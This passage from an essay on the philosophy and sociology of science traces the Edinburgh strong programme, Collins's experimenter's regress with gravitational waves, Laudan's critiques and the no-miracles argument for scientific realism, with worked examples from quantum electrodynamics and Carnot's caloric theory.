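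But Lenard and Stark never had a rival theory that could calculate the spectrum of an atom without the mathematics they despised, and not all loyal Nazis wanted one. Howard (2013), in *Quantum Mechanics in Context*, discusses Pascual Jordan, a founder of quantum mechanics who had joined the Nazi party. In 1936 Jordan published a textbook on the theory in which he praised Bohr, whose mother was Jewish. He called it *Anschauliche Quantentheorie*, "intuitive quantum theory", claiming for modern physics the quality that its enemies said it lacked.

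Himmler advised Heisenberg to separate scientific results from the people who had produced them, and many physicists taught relativity without naming Einstein. In November 1940 supporters and opponents of "German physics" met in Munich to settle their differences. The supporters had to agree that theoretical physics was indispensable to physics, that experiments had confirmed special relativity, and that quantum theory was the only known way to describe atoms quantitatively. The movement never recovered, and in 1942 Heisenberg became head of Germany's leading physics institute, in Berlin.

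## The strong programme and its critics, 1973 to 1985

In 1971 Forman explained one belief of one group of physicists by the culture around them. In a 1973 article on the sociology of mathematics, David Bloor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, outlined a "strong programme" in which sociologists would look for the causes of all scientific beliefs, including those that engineers rely on. His colleague Barry Barnes published a book-length version in 1974, and Bloor's own book, *Knowledge and Social Imagery*, came out in 1976.

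Bloor and Barnes belonged to the Science Studies Unit, which the university had set up in the 1960s to teach science students about science and society. The unit's director, David Edge, had been a radio astronomer, Barnes a research chemist, and their colleague Steven Shapin a geneticist. Bloor had trained in mathematics, philosophy and experimental psychology. He told Briatte that they shared habits of thought from the sciences, and so looked for causes when they studied knowledge. They thought they were extending science to a new subject, but many of their critics thought they were attacking science.

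### The exemption for natural science

Mannheim had not gone this far, because he largely exempted mathematics and natural science from his claim that social position conditions thinking. Nobody can tell from "twice two is four" who first worked it out or what class they belonged to. He held that a subject needs a social explanation only where it does not develop by its own logic.

In a 1984 lecture printed in *Scientific Knowledge Socialized* (Hronszky, Feher and Dajka 1988), Bloor found much the same rule in two later philosophers of science, Imre Lakatos and Larry Laudan. Lakatos divided the history of science into an internal part, in which scientists follow rational methods, and an external part containing everything else. He left only the external part to sociologists and psychologists. Laudan wrote that when a thinker does what is rational, "we need enquire no further into the causes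 of his action".

Sociologists had mostly accepted this division of labour. Ambrogi Alvarez (1996), in *Sociological Studies and Philosophical Studies*, points out that Bloor addressed his book first to sociologists and then to philosophers, because sociologists had avoided the content of science. Bloor called his programme "strong" to distinguish it from the weak view that social causes can only distort beliefs. Many critics took him to mean that social causes alone determine what scientists believe.

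In the 1973 article Bloor argued that even arithmetic involves custom that a sociologist can study. Mathematics was the hardest case, because the right way to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 seems to have been fixed before any society existed. Bloor used an argument from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein that any finite run of examples fits many rules, including one that adds 2 up to 1,000 and 4 after that. A pupil who follows that rule has not contradicted any of the examples, but her teacher will correct her because people with the usual training continue differently.

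Bloor and Barnes learned to look for such customs in science from Thomas Kuhn, whose *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) described scientists learning their trade more from worked examples than from explicit rules. *The Pendulum as a Social Institution* (Bloor 2016) takes an example from Kuhn's 1961 paper on measurement. Physics textbooks often print a column of predicted numbers beside a column of measured ones, say 1.414 beside 1.418. The two differ by about 0.3 per cent, and no rule common to all the sciences settles whether that is close enough. Kuhn concluded that students learn from such tables what their profession counts as "reasonable agreement", and that the standard varies between fields and periods. But he did not think physicists could make any theory agree with any measurement by relaxing the standard. He disliked what the Edinburgh sociologists made of his work,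 and in 1992 he called the claims of the strong programme "absurd: an example of deconstruction gone mad".

### The four tenets

Bloor summed up the programme in four tenets, which Kusch, in *Scientific Realism and Social Epistemology*, quotes in full:

1. Causality: sociologists look for the conditions that bring about beliefs. Bloor immediately adds that there will be "other types of causes apart from social ones".
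2. Impartiality: true and false beliefs, rational and irrational ones, successes and failures all need explaining.
3. Symmetry: the same types of cause explain both sides of these divisions.
4. Reflexivity: sociologists must be able to explain sociology in the same way.

A historian who explained all true beliefs by evidence and all false ones by prejudice would be impartial in Bloor's sense, because she would explain both, but she would break his rule of symmetry. That rule requires her to explain true and false beliefs by the same kinds of cause, though the particular causes may differ. Engineers similarly use the same mechanics to explain why one bridge stands and another falls, though the loads and materials differ.

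Bloor included reflexivity partly to meet an old objection. If social causes produce everybody's beliefs, they also produced the sociologist's belief that this is so, and nobody seems to have a reason to accept it. Bloor replied that the objection works only if a belief with a social cause must be false or unfounded, which he denied. This is a good reply, but it applies equally to other people's beliefs. Finding a social cause of a physicist's belief gives nobody a reason to doubt it, unless the sociologist also shows that the cause would have been at work whether or not the belief was true.

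Members of the unit had different aims for the programme. In *Levels of Reflexivity*, Manier noted that Bloor hoped to find general laws connecting social causes with beliefs, and thought that Bloor's programme differed fundamentally from Barnes's. No such laws have become established. In a volume edited by Hronszky and colleagues, the philosopher Mary Hesse reported that followers of the programme had come to accept the ordinary standards of historians, who mostly look for the causes of particular events.

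### Phrenology in Edinburgh

Shapin's studies of phrenology in the 1970s are among the best-known applications of the programme. Franz Josef Gall and Johann Spurzheim had taught that the mind consists of about 30 inborn faculties, such as "amativeness" and "tune", each with its own organ in the brain. They thought that a stronger faculty had a larger organ and that the skull followed the shape of the brain, so that a phrenologist could judge a person's character by feeling the head. In early nineteenth-century Edinburgh, the theory's main supporters came from the rising middle classes, while the university's philosophers and the older elite largely opposed it.

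Shapin borrowed from anthropologists the idea that people everywhere have three interests in knowledge of nature: predicting and controlling natural events, defending or challenging the social order, and making sense of their own situation. According to Kusch, Shapin found all three among the phrenologists.

The phrenologists' interest in the brain was real. They mapped its folds in great detail and recognised that its grey and white matter have different functions and that it consists mainly of fibres. But their theory also suited people whose trades were growing while the old hierarchy weakened. Traditional philosophers had recognised only six mental faculties, whereas phrenologists divided the mind into about 30 distinct talents, which made a society with many specialised occupations look natural. The new faculty of "conscientiousness" explained why people compared their standing with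 that of others, as they had to in a more competitive economy. Philosophers had also long likened the elite's rule over manual workers to the spirit's rule over the body. Phrenologists brought spirit and body closer together by making the brain the organ of the mind.

Shapin's explanation clearly fits the first three tenets. He gives causes for the phrenologists' beliefs, explains them without first sorting them into true and false, and uses the same interests to explain why phrenologists accepted both the claims that anatomists still accept and those that nobody accepts now.

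But phrenology is an easy test of the programme, because a defender of the weak view would also expect social causes behind a discredited theory. The programme was new in that it sought to explain accepted theories too. The study is most informative about the parts of phrenology that were right. Class interest may explain why a lawyer's clerk in Edinburgh took up the subject, but not why the phrenologists found fibres when they dissected a brain, since they would have found them whatever their class. Their opponents dissected too. In the 1820s the philosopher William Hamilton argued against the theory by citing the frontal sinuses, hollow spaces in the bone behind the brow, which prevent anyone from judging the front of the brain from the outside of the head. Hamilton may have had social reasons for wanting phrenology to be false, but the sinuses were real, and the four tenets allow a historian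 to say so, because observation may be one of the types of cause on both sides.

### Belief as a joint product

Bloor and Barnes needed a theory of knowledge to explain how observation and social causes combine. They took much of it from Hesse, with whom Bloor had studied at Cambridge. Kuznetsov considers her network model a crucial resource that let them reject older versions of empiricism while still holding that knowledge depends on experience.

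The model starts with how people learn to classify things. Kuhn imagined a small boy walking through a park with his father, who points out swans, geese and ducks. The boy calls a goose a swan, his father corrects him, and after a few more mistakes he can name the birds as well as his father. Nobody has given him a definition. Every bird resembles every other in some ways and differs from it in others, so he has had to learn which resemblances matter to the people around him and ignore many others. Bloor, in *Durkheim and Mauss revisited* (1982), thought scientists do the same when they liken light to waves or a gas to a swarm of tiny balls. In every judgement of similarity, people disregard differences they could detect.

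In Hesse's model, people also connect their classes by laws, such as "fire is hot" and "wood floats". The classes and laws together form a network, and people can revise any part of it to protect the others. Bouterse (2016), in *Nature and history*, discusses Bloor's example of the whale. Suppose that a community believes three things:

- animals that suckle their young are mammals;
- mammals are land animals;
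- everything that lives in the sea is a fish.

Suppose a community classes animals that live in the sea as fish and animals that suckle their young as mammals, and treats the two classes as separate. It then has no place for the whale, which does both. It could allow mammals to live in the sea, or call the whale a fish and accept that some fish suckle their young. Either change would remove the contradiction, and the facts about whales don't determine which one people make. In 1818 a New York jury had to decide whether whale oil was fish oil, which by law had to be inspected for a fee. A leading naturalist testified that whales are not fish, but the jury decided that the oil was fish oil.

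This is another case of underdetermination, which the physicist Pierre Duhem had described in physics early in the twentieth century. Scientists test a theory together with many other assumptions, so when a prediction fails they can blame one of those assumptions instead. Bloor's example was phlogiston, a substance that eighteenth-century chemists thought metals gave off when they burned. The ash, or calx, weighed more than the metal, which was a problem for a theory in which the metal lost something. Some chemists replied that water enters the calx as the phlogiston leaves, and the extra weight then counted in favour of the revised theory.

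Convention partly determines what people do at such points. In 1903 the French sociologists Émile Durkheim and Marcel Mauss had proposed that people base their classification of things on how they classify themselves. Bloor revived the idea in his 1982 article and applied it to the chemist Robert Boyle. During the English Civil War, radical sects had taught that God is present throughout nature and that matter moves itself, which suggested that ordinary people might do without bishops and kings. Boyle held that matter is inert and moves only because God set it in motion from outside. Bloor argued that Boyle and later Newton arranged their basic classification of things in a way that supported the social order they favoured.

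This may well be true of Boyle's view that matter is inert, which none of his experiments established. It is much less plausible for his best-known result, that doubling the pressure on trapped air halves its volume. He found this by pouring mercury into a bent glass tube to squeeze the air at one end. A member of a radical sect who thought the air was alive would have read the same numbers from the tube.

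Bloor's general theory allows for this difference. In his book he compared belief to the parallelogram of forces in mechanics. If one rope pulls a cart east with a force of 3 units and another pulls it north with a force of 4, the combined force is 5 in a direction between them, and a change in either pull will change the cart's course. One pull stands for experience and the other for the beliefs people already hold, largely from their training. Two communities with the same experience may therefore reach different beliefs, and a community with fixed conventions may change its mind because of what it observes.

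In the strong programme, nature is one of the causes of belief. Bloor wrote in 1976 that the sociology of knowledge presupposes that the senses are reliable, and that "no retreat from these assumptions is permissible". In 1982 he and Barnes agreed that when two groups believe different things, "any differential exposure to reality must be allowed for". In *Sociology of knowledge* (1998), Bloor wrote that natural reasoning and sense experience are necessary but not sufficient for scientific knowledge, and that conventions and institutions supply the rest.

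Bloor was less consistent about how to explain why scientists accept the theories they do. He sometimes argued that because experience does not settle the choice, sociologists should explain it by traditions, authority and interests. He also argued that when two scientists disagree, as Robert Millikan and Felix Ehrenhaft did about the charge of the electron, nature can be left out of the explanation because it was the same for both. Bouterse finds a gap in the first argument, which relies on underdetermination. To show that nature can be left out, Bloor would have to show that scientists would have held the same theories whatever the evidence had been, which nobody has tried to do. Evidence that leaves several theories open can still be the reason scientists rejected the others. If whales had gills and laid eggs, for example, the New York jury would have had nothing to decide.

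### How the programme explains success

Bloor and Barnes could therefore partly explain why science works. People act on their network of beliefs, and when an expectation fails, they adjust the network until the trouble stops. Eventually it leads them to expect roughly what happens, at least in the areas they have investigated. On this account, centuries of adapting to experience can make a science reliable without luck, even though its practitioners learned it from authorities and hold it partly by convention.

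Bloor's main example shows how a network can succeed while one of its central terms refers to nothing. In the 1780s Joseph Priestley believed that a calx turns back into metal by absorbing phlogiston, and that "inflammable air", which we call hydrogen, was phlogiston or contained much of it. He put some red calx of lead in a vessel of inflammable air standing over water and heated it with a burning lens. If he was right, the calx would absorb the gas and become lead. The calx did become lead, and the water rose in the vessel as the gas disappeared.

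According to modern chemistry, the hydrogen had combined with oxygen from the calx to form water. Priestley at first missed this water because his vessel already stood over water. Chemists who later worked over mercury found it, and the supporters of phlogiston had to adjust the theory to account for it. Bloor argued that Priestley could not compare his theory directly with reality. He could only compare what it led him to expect with what he saw, and for a while the two agreed.

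Bloor and Barnes therefore credited success to the whole network. Priestley's prediction depended on the idea of phlogiston and on what chemists had learned about which calxes yield which metals and how gases behave over water. Its success did not show that phlogiston existed. Similarly, engineers could improve the steam engine while believing that heat was a fluid called caloric.

Hesse pointed out, following Duhem, that the elementary laws of light remain true whether physicists think of light as particles or as waves. Light that enters water at 45 degrees to the vertical bends to about 32 degrees, and a lens maker can rely on the law behind these figures under either model. Her remarks suggest that if the same laws keep working while the models around them change, some parts of a network deserve more credit for its success than others, and it is misleading to credit only the whole.

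Adaptation explains why a theory fits what people have already tested, but it doesn't obviously explain why a theory should be right about something nobody had yet observed, since people couldn't have corrected the theory in response to failures there.

### Collins and the search for gravitational waves

Critics often treated Harry Collins, then at the University of Bath, as a member of the Edinburgh school, but he took a different view of the material world. In 1981 he wrote that nature plays only "a small or non-existent role" when scientists build their knowledge. In Collins (2014), *Symmetry, Forced Asymmetry, Direct Apprehension and Elective Modernism*, he explains that by 1981 he was recommending a method in which sociologists should act as though nature does not affect what people come to believe about it, but may remain agnostic about whether it does. Bloor told Briatte that this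 was idealism, though only methodological, and that the Edinburgh group did not share it.

Collins's main scientific case was the search for gravitational waves. According to Einstein's general theory of relativity, moving masses send out ripples in space, which very slightly stretch and squeeze whatever they pass through. In the 1960s the physicist Joseph Weber hung large aluminium cylinders fitted with sensors to detect the slightest ringing. Traffic and heat also make a cylinder ring, so he looked for moments when two cylinders about 1,000 kilometres apart responded together. In 1969 he announced that he had found such moments. Other groups built detectors and detected no waves, and by 1975 nearly all physicists had concluded that Weber was mistaken.

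Collins interviewed the physicists and asked how they had reached this conclusion. *Scientific Rationality and the "Even Stronger Program"*, by Iseda, sets out the argument that they faced a circle. A good detector is one that gives the correct result. The correct result depends on whether detectable waves are reaching the Earth, and physicists need a good detector to find that out. Collins called this the experimenter's regress. People in an established field escape it because they already know what a working instrument should show, but in 1970 nobody knew what a working gravitational wave detector should show. Collins found that physicists judged the experiments partly by factors such as the experimenter's honesty, reputation, personality and nationality, and whether he worked in industry or at a university.

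Physicists could also calibrate a detector by giving its cylinder a small electrical push of known strength and checking whether it registered. Weber's detector did worse on this test than his critics' detectors. Collins replied that physicists who relied on the test were making a conservative choice, because they assumed that gravitational waves affect a cylinder much as an electrical push does. He thought Weber's results might have led to a very different physics if physicists had chosen otherwise.

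The physicist and historian Allan Franklin used the published record to answer Collins in 1994. Weber had processed his data with a non-linear method and his critics mostly used a linear one, so Weber could blame their failure on this difference. But some critics also tried his method and still found nothing. Weber also admitted an error in his analysis. He once reported that his detector and one in Rochester had responded at the same time, but the two records turned out to use clocks about four hours apart. He had found agreement between unrelated events, which suggests that his procedure could find it in noise. Franklin concluded that the physicists had decided the matter reasonably, even though they had no fixed rule for doing so.

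In a surprisingly mild reply, Collins wrote that he had never said the physicists were unreasonable, only that "'reasonableness' is a social category; it is not drawn from physics". Iseda thinks "social" has changed meaning here. It first referred to influences other than evidence, such as nationality and reputation, but now covers anything scientists work out together, including how to weigh evidence. Collins is right in the second sense, but Franklin can then agree that the outcome was social and still explain it by the failed replications and the mistake about the clocks.

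On 14 September 2015, the two detectors of the Laser Interferometer Gravitational-Wave Observatory (LIGO), 3,000 kilometres apart in the United States, recorded the same signal within about seven thousandths of a second of each other. Each detector uses laser beams to compare the lengths of its two four-kilometre arms. The difference in length had changed by about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ metres, roughly a four-hundredth of the width of a proton. The signal had the shape that general relativity predicts for two black holes, each about 30 times as massive as the Sun, spiralling together and merging.

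The 2015 detection confirmed that gravitational waves exist and can be detected on Earth. It also made Weber's claim look even less likely, since the signal was many thousands of times too weak for his cylinders to register. But it does not explain what physicists did in 1975. They could not have known about it, and most of Weber's critics believed in gravitational waves too. They doubted that waves strong enough to shake his cylinders were arriving as often as he claimed.

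Collins had by then spent more than 40 years among these physicists, and he read their emails as the discovery unfolded. In *Gravity's Kiss* (2017) he accepted that the detection was real and described how they convinced themselves of it. They first had to rule out a drill, because in 2010 the project's leaders had secretly fed in a false signal, and the team had written a complete paper on it before learning that it was fake. This time nobody had planned a test, but the physicists still considered whether a malicious insider could have faked the signal. Most physicists elsewhere accepted the result almost at once, although no other group had an instrument that could check it. Collins saw this as support for his view that scientists take nearly everything they know on trust. In his 2014 article he had compared the results a scientist witnesses directly to "tiny corks bobbing on a huge sea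 of trust".

Besides trust, another way out of the regress was to detect the same event with a different kind of instrument. In August 2017 LIGO and a third detector, in Italy, picked up gravitational waves from two colliding neutron stars. A satellite recorded a burst of gamma rays less than two seconds later, and within hours astronomers had found a new point of light in a galaxy in the right part of the sky. Telescopes and gamma-ray detectors do not rely on gravitational waves, so astronomers could trust them without first deciding whether LIGO worked. The regress is a serious problem mainly while only one kind of instrument can detect a phenomenon.

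### Laudan against symmetry

Laudan published his main criticism of Bloor, "The Pseudo-Science of Science?", in 1981. He concentrated on symmetry, which Feher (1996) reports he divided into three claims: that the same types of cause explain both true and false beliefs, both rational and irrational beliefs, and both successful and unsuccessful beliefs. A historian could accept one of these claims and reject another.

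Laudan disagreed most strongly with the strong programme about rationality. He counted a belief as rational if the believer could give reasons for it and had those reasons before adopting it. An astronomer who expects a comet because she has calculated its orbit has reasoned her way to her belief, while someone who expects it because of a vague feeling has not. Laudan thought the two beliefs needed different types of explanation because different processes produced them. The astronomer's reasons explain her belief, while the other person's belief has to be explained by psychological or social causes.

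Bloor replied the same year that Laudan had shifted the meaning of "rational" from a description of what happens in a person's mind to a term of praise that applied to whole groups. The shift matters because people also reason their way to beliefs that Laudan would not want to praise.

Feher presses this point with an example from the philosopher William Newton-Smith: someone who believes there are seven planets because there are seven virtues. This person had a reason before forming the belief, so the belief is rational by Laudan's definition. If Laudan objects that the reason is bad, he has to say by whose standards. Kepler thought that the Moon's attraction causes the tides, and Galileo dismissed the idea as occult. By our standards, Kepler was largely right and Galileo's own theory of the tides was wrong. Feher argues that if the type of explanation depends on whether the reasons are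 good, historians would have had to change their explanation of Kepler's belief when scientific opinion changed, even though nothing about Kepler had changed.

This defeats Laudan's definition but leaves his comparison largely intact. Calculating an orbit is a different process from having a vague feeling, and a much better way to predict comets. A historian who follows the symmetry principle needs some way to record that difference. Freedman (2005) similarly objects that, by insisting on symmetry, the sociologists leave out norms of rationality, which are among the causes of what people believe.

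In his 1984 lecture Bloor attacked Laudan's approach more ambitiously, comparing it with the way devout historians used to write the history of the Church. Those historians thought true doctrine had come down from the apostles by divine inspiration, so only heresy needed a worldly explanation, such as ambition or sin. In the nineteenth century the German theologian Ferdinand Christian Baur and his followers at Tübingen explained both orthodoxy and heresy by studying the rival parties in the early Church and the compromises between them. Baur did not mean to attack Christianity, though people accused him of it. To show how close the parallel was, Bloor rewrote Laudan's sentence about rational thinkers to apply to Christians: when they believe what is orthodox, "we need enquire no further".

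He added that if both parties to a scientific dispute are reasoning well, rationality cannot explain why they disagree, so the historian has to look for another explanation. Laudan could avoid this conclusion only by judging one party irrational, which is often implausible.

Bloor was right that historians should not stop asking questions when they reach a belief they share. The parallel with the Church, though, is weaker than he suggested. A historian has no independent way to find out whom God inspired, but she can often find out who had seen which measurements. Scientists also come to agree. When Bothe and Geiger showed in 1925 that X-rays and electrons recoil together, supporters of the theory of Bohr, Kramers and Slater gave it up, in Copenhagen as well as in Germany. The evidence had changed, while their interests had not. Bloor's first tenet allows a sociologist to cite the new evidence,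 and it is hard to see how she could otherwise explain the change of mind.

### Which version is sociologism?

If sociologism means taking social facts as the fundamental explanation of belief, the Edinburgh theory is not sociologism, because it treats experience and convention as joint causes, neither more basic than the other. Edinburgh case studies can give a different impression because the researchers looked for social causes and wrote mostly about those. Collins's sentence of 1981 is sociologism if he meant it literally. If he meant it as a method, it is sociologism only while the research lasts. But a sociologist who acts as though nature has no effect on belief cannot find out how large the effect is, so she can't use her results to show that it is small.

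Agassi's charge of circularity fits Bloor and Barnes better when it concerns standards. In 1982 they denied that any norms of rationality hold outside a particular culture. If that is so, nothing beyond a community could show that its ways of judging beliefs are bad, and the charge applies. But the work of their colleague Shapin gives a reason to doubt their denial. He took it for granted that people everywhere have an interest in predicting and controlling nature. If they do, members of any community can ask whether their ways of forming beliefs lead to predictions that come true, and the answer will not depend only on what the community thinks.

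## The argument from success, 1975 to the present

Bloor and Barnes explained the success of science by adaptation, but realists are most impressed by theories that correctly predict something nobody had yet checked. In 1975 the American philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that every philosophy except realism makes the success of science a miracle. Philosophers now call this the no-miracles argument. As Dyck notes in *On No-Miracles and the Base-Rate Fallacy* (2023), Putnam credited it to the philosopher Richard Boyd, and others had published rougher versions in the early 1960s.

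### The electron's magnetism

The most precise success in physics concerns the electron, which behaves like a tiny magnet. Physicists express the strength of this magnet as a number, *g*/2. In 1928 Paul Dirac's equation for the electron gave *g*/2 = 1. Quantum electrodynamics, the theory of electrons and light that physicists had worked out by about 1950, adds a small correction, because even in empty space an electron interacts with the electromagnetic field around it:

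*g*/2 = 1 + 0.5(α/π) − 0.3285(α/π)² + 1.1812(α/π)³ − …

Here α is the fine-structure constant, about 1/137.036. The first correction gives 1.001161410, the second lowers this to 1.001159637, and the third raises it to 1.001159652. Physicists have calculated five corrections. The fifth involves 12,672 diagrams, each representing a different way the electron can emit and reabsorb light.

For *Measurement of the Electron Magnetic Moment*, Fan, Myers and colleagues (2022) held a single electron in a magnetic field, in a trap cooled to a twentieth of a degree above absolute zero. The electron circles at one frequency, and the direction of its magnetism turns at a slightly higher one. The ratio of the second frequency to the first is *g*/2, whatever the strength of the field.

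To make a prediction, physicists also need a measured value of α, which they get from how fast an atom recoils when it absorbs light. A group in Berkeley used caesium in 2018 and a group in Paris used rubidium in 2020. Their values differ by more than five times the uncertainty, so there are two predictions. *Lepton Magnetic Moments* compares both with the measurement, as does *Probing a Light Scalar Boson*, a plan to search for a new particle.

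| | *g*/2 | Measured minus predicted, in parts per trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Measured | 1.00115965218059 | |
| Predicted, rubidium value of α | 1.00115965218023 | 0.36 ± 0.16 |
| Predicted, caesium value of α | 1.00115965218161 | −1.02 ± 0.26 |

The rubidium figures come from *Lepton Magnetic Moments* (2026) and the caesium figures from *Probing a Light Scalar Boson with a few-MeV Proton Beam Deep Underground* (2025). Gabrielse and Venanzoni (2025), in *Measured Lepton Magnetic Moments*, conclude that until physicists resolve the conflict over α, they can say only that theory and measurement agree to about 0.7 parts in a trillion. The same proportional error in the distance to the Moon would be about a quarter of a millimetre.

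Applied to this example, the no-miracles argument runs as follows:

1. Quantum electrodynamics predicts *g*/2 correctly to about one part in a trillion.
2. If the theory is approximately true of electrons and light, we should expect it to succeed like this.
3. If it is not, its success is an enormous coincidence, because nothing else would explain it.
4. The theory is therefore probably approximately true.

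Lyons (2003), in *Explaining the Success of a Scientific Theory*, objects to the second step. A theory predicts almost nothing until scientists combine it with other assumptions, and a true theory can give a false prediction if one of those assumptions is false. The conflict over α illustrates his point. At least one of the two values must be wrong, and even a true theory would give a wrong prediction if combined with it.

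Fan and colleagues kept their measurement blind to every earlier measurement and prediction, to guard against looking for mistakes only until the numbers agreed. The theorists' safeguard was to compare two independent calculations of part of the fifth correction, which disagreed by about five times their uncertainty. Aoyama, Hayakawa and colleagues (2024), in *Verification of the tenth-Order QED contribution to the anomalous magnetic moment*, divided the calculation into 389 pieces and compared the two calculations piece by piece. No single piece was clearly wrong, but in 98 of them small errors had mostly gone in the same direction. They recalculated those 98 with far more computing time, and the disagreement disappeared. The change was less than half the uncertainty of the measurement, so they can't have been steering towards the measured value.

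### Van Fraassen's reply

Bas van Fraassen rejected the third step in 1980. He suggested that mice run from cats because mice that failed to run left no descendants, not because a mouse correctly identifies the cat as its enemy. In the same way, scientists discard theories that fail, so it is no miracle that the theories they still hold are successful.

Realists answer that this explains why we hold successful theories, but not why each of them succeeds. An orchestra that hires by audition will be full of good violinists, but the audition doesn't explain how any of them came to play well. We would have to look at their training and talent for that. Lyons points out that van Fraassen noticed this gap himself in a footnote.

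Selection also cannot favour a theory for successes that come later. In 1947 Polykarp Kusch and Henry Foley measured *g*/2 as 1.00119, give or take 0.00005. So when physicists adopted quantum electrodynamics, they could have rejected a rival only for errors in the first five decimal places. The theory has since proved correct in about seven more. Freeman Dyson, who helped to create it, later wrote to Gabrielse that he was surprised anyone could get such precise predictions from it.

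Van Fraassen can still say that the theory succeeds because everything it implies about observable things is true. This covers predictions nobody has checked yet. The philosopher Alan Musgrave asked what could explain so many true predictions except the truth of the theory. Van Fraassen thinks explanation has to stop somewhere, as it does for realists when they reach the fundamental laws. But it seems odd to stop here when physicists offer an explanation of the electron's magnetism.

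### Caloric and the steam engine

In 1981, the year his attack on the symmetry principle appeared, Larry Laudan published an equally influential attack on realism. He listed a dozen once-successful theories that scientists now consider false, including theories of the crystalline spheres in ancient astronomy, the humours in medicine, phlogiston, caloric and the ether. If so many successful theories were about things that don't exist, he argued, success is a poor sign of truth. Others turned this into the pessimistic induction, which holds that since most successful theories of the past were false, today's probably are too.

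Caloric is one of the hardest cases for realists. Around 1800 many scientists thought heat was a weightless fluid, called caloric, that flowed from hot things to cold ones and could not be created or destroyed. In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot used this idea to calculate how much work a steam engine can do. He compared the engine to a water mill, where falling water turns the wheel and as much water leaves as enters. Carnot thought caloric likewise drives an engine by "falling" from the hot boiler to the cold condenser, without being used up.

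He then imagined a reversible engine, which can also run backwards, using work to lift caloric from the condenser to the boiler. If somebody built a better engine, which got more work from the same fall of caloric, they could use part of that work to run the reversible engine backwards, return all the caloric to the boiler, and still have work left over. Carnot considered this impossible. He concluded that no engine can get more work than a reversible one from the same heat, and that the maximum work depends only on the amount of heat and the temperatures of the boiler and condenser, not on whether the engine runs on steam, air or alcohol.

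Engineering students still learn this result. With a boiler at 150 °C and a condenser at 40 °C, or 423 and 313 degrees above absolute zero, an engine can turn at most 1 − 313/423, or 26 per cent, of the heat into work. In the 1840s James Joule showed that work turns into heat at a fixed rate, so heat cannot be a fluid whose quantity never changes, as Carnot's theory assumed. In a perfect engine with these temperatures, 26 of every 100 units of heat become work and 74 reach the condenser, whereas under Carnot's theory all 100 would reach it. In 1850 Rudolf Clausius kept Carnot's conclusion about temperatures but gave it a new proof, which assumed that heat never flows unaided from a cold body to a hot one.

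### Three ways to retreat

Realists have responded to Laudan by weakening their claim, and many now count only **novel predictions** as evidence of truth, meaning predictions of something not used in building the theory. This rules out the crystalline spheres as a counterexample, since astronomers had adjusted them to fit motions they already knew, but it doesn't rule out caloric. In 1849 James Thomson used Carnot's theory, which assumed caloric, to predict that pressure lowers the freezing point of water by 0.0075 °C for each extra atmosphere. His brother William, later Lord Kelvin, put ice and water under 16.8 atmospheres and found a drop of 0.129 °C, close to the 0.126 °C implied by James's figure.

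Lyons lists 13 theories that made successful novel predictions and are false by present standards. Realists can call one of them, Newton's mechanics, approximately true, because it is very nearly right for anything that moves much more slowly than light. It is harder for them to say this of a theory that describes a fluid that does not exist.

Selective realists therefore believe only the parts of a theory that its successful predictions depended on. James Thomson's prediction depended on Carnot's claim about temperatures, but not on the conservation of caloric. He thought no heat turned into work, but over such a tiny difference in temperature hardly any does, so his mistake made no difference to the prediction. If the successful predictions came from the parts that survive in modern physics, caloric is no counterexample.

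The philosopher Kyle Stanford objected that realists identify these parts with hindsight, by looking at what modern physics has kept and crediting the success to that. Carnot's proof did use the conservation of caloric, since he needed to return all of it to the boiler. James Clerk Maxwell could not imagine waves of light without an ether to carry them, so he would hardly have considered the ether an idle part of his theory.

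Scientists have sometimes been able to tell in advance, however. When Antoine Lavoisier and Pierre-Simon Laplace published their measurements of heat in 1783, they described two hypotheses, that heat is a fluid and that it is a motion of particles. They did not choose between them, and used only principles that held under both. A selective realist in 1783 could have believed those principles and suspended judgement about the fluid. This policy works only when somebody has thought of the alternative, and Stanford's deeper worry is that scientists often fail to do so.

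In 1989 the British philosopher John Worrall proposed that mathematical structure survives when one theory replaces another. In the 1820s Augustin Fresnel assumed that light is a vibration in an elastic ether and worked out how much of it a transparent surface reflects. For light that falls straight onto glass, the fraction is ((*n* − 1)/(*n* + 1))², where *n* measures how strongly the glass bends light. With *n* = 1.5, this comes to 4 per cent. Maxwell's theory, in which light consists of changing electric and magnetic fields, gives the same formula, and physicists kept it when they abandoned the ether. Worrall concluded that Fresnel was wrong about what light is but right about its structure.

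This fits light very well, and it would also let a realist accept the equations that Bohm's theory shares with standard quantum mechanics. It fits chemistry badly because, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, no mathematical limit turns Lavoisier's oxygen theory into Priestley's phlogiston theory. The mathematician Max Newman raised a more basic problem in 1928. If all we know about the unobservable world is that its members stand in some relations with a certain pattern, we know almost nothing, because any collection with enough members can be arranged in that pattern. To say more, a structural realist has to specify which relations she means, and she is then describing more than structure. Of the three retreats, belief in the working parts seems the most defensible, provided realists admit they will sometimes pick the wrong parts.

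### How many theories are true?

In 2000 the philosopher Colin Howson objected to the no-miracles argument that successful theories may often be false even if false theories rarely succeed. Dyck explains the objection with a medical test that gives the right answer 95 per cent of the time, whether or not the person tested has the disease. If one person in 1,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has less than a 2 per cent chance of having it, because nearly all the positive results come from healthy people. Most people forget to consider how common the disease is, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy.

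Suppose that scientists have 1,000 candidate theories, that 10 of them are true, and that all 10 succeed. If 5 per cent of the 990 false theories also succeed, there will be about 50 successful false theories, and the probability that a successful theory is true will be about 10/60, or 17 per cent. If only 0.1 per cent of the false theories succeed, there will be about one, and the probability rises to about 10/11, or 91 per cent.

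The number of true theories is the same in both cases, but the second test is more severe, in that a false theory is less likely to pass it. Realists therefore have good reason to rely on predictions such as that of *g*/2 rather than on success in general. A theory that gave a random value between 1.001 and 1.002 would have about a two-in-a-billion chance of coming within a trillionth of the measured value.

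But rival theories are not random guesses. Somebody could keep the equations of quantum electrodynamics and give a different account of what lies behind them, as Bohm did for quantum mechanics, and the new theory would be certain to pass the test. A measurement, however precise, cannot distinguish between theories that predict the same result, and it can support only what they have in common.

The answer also depends on how many of the theories were true to begin with:

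| True theories among 1,000 | If 5% of false theories succeed | If 0.1% of false theories succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 50% |
| 10 | 17% | 91% |
| 100 | 69% | 99% |

Nobody knows which row is right. Howson suggested that people use their own degree of confidence as the starting figure. Scientists with different training might then start in different rows, and they would still disagree widely after a lenient test, but severe tests would bring them closer to agreement. If a theory passes a second, independent test as severe as the first, even someone who started in the top row should be 99.9 per cent confident in it. Training and culture can therefore affect scientists' initial confidence without determining their final confidence, unless some of them start at zero.

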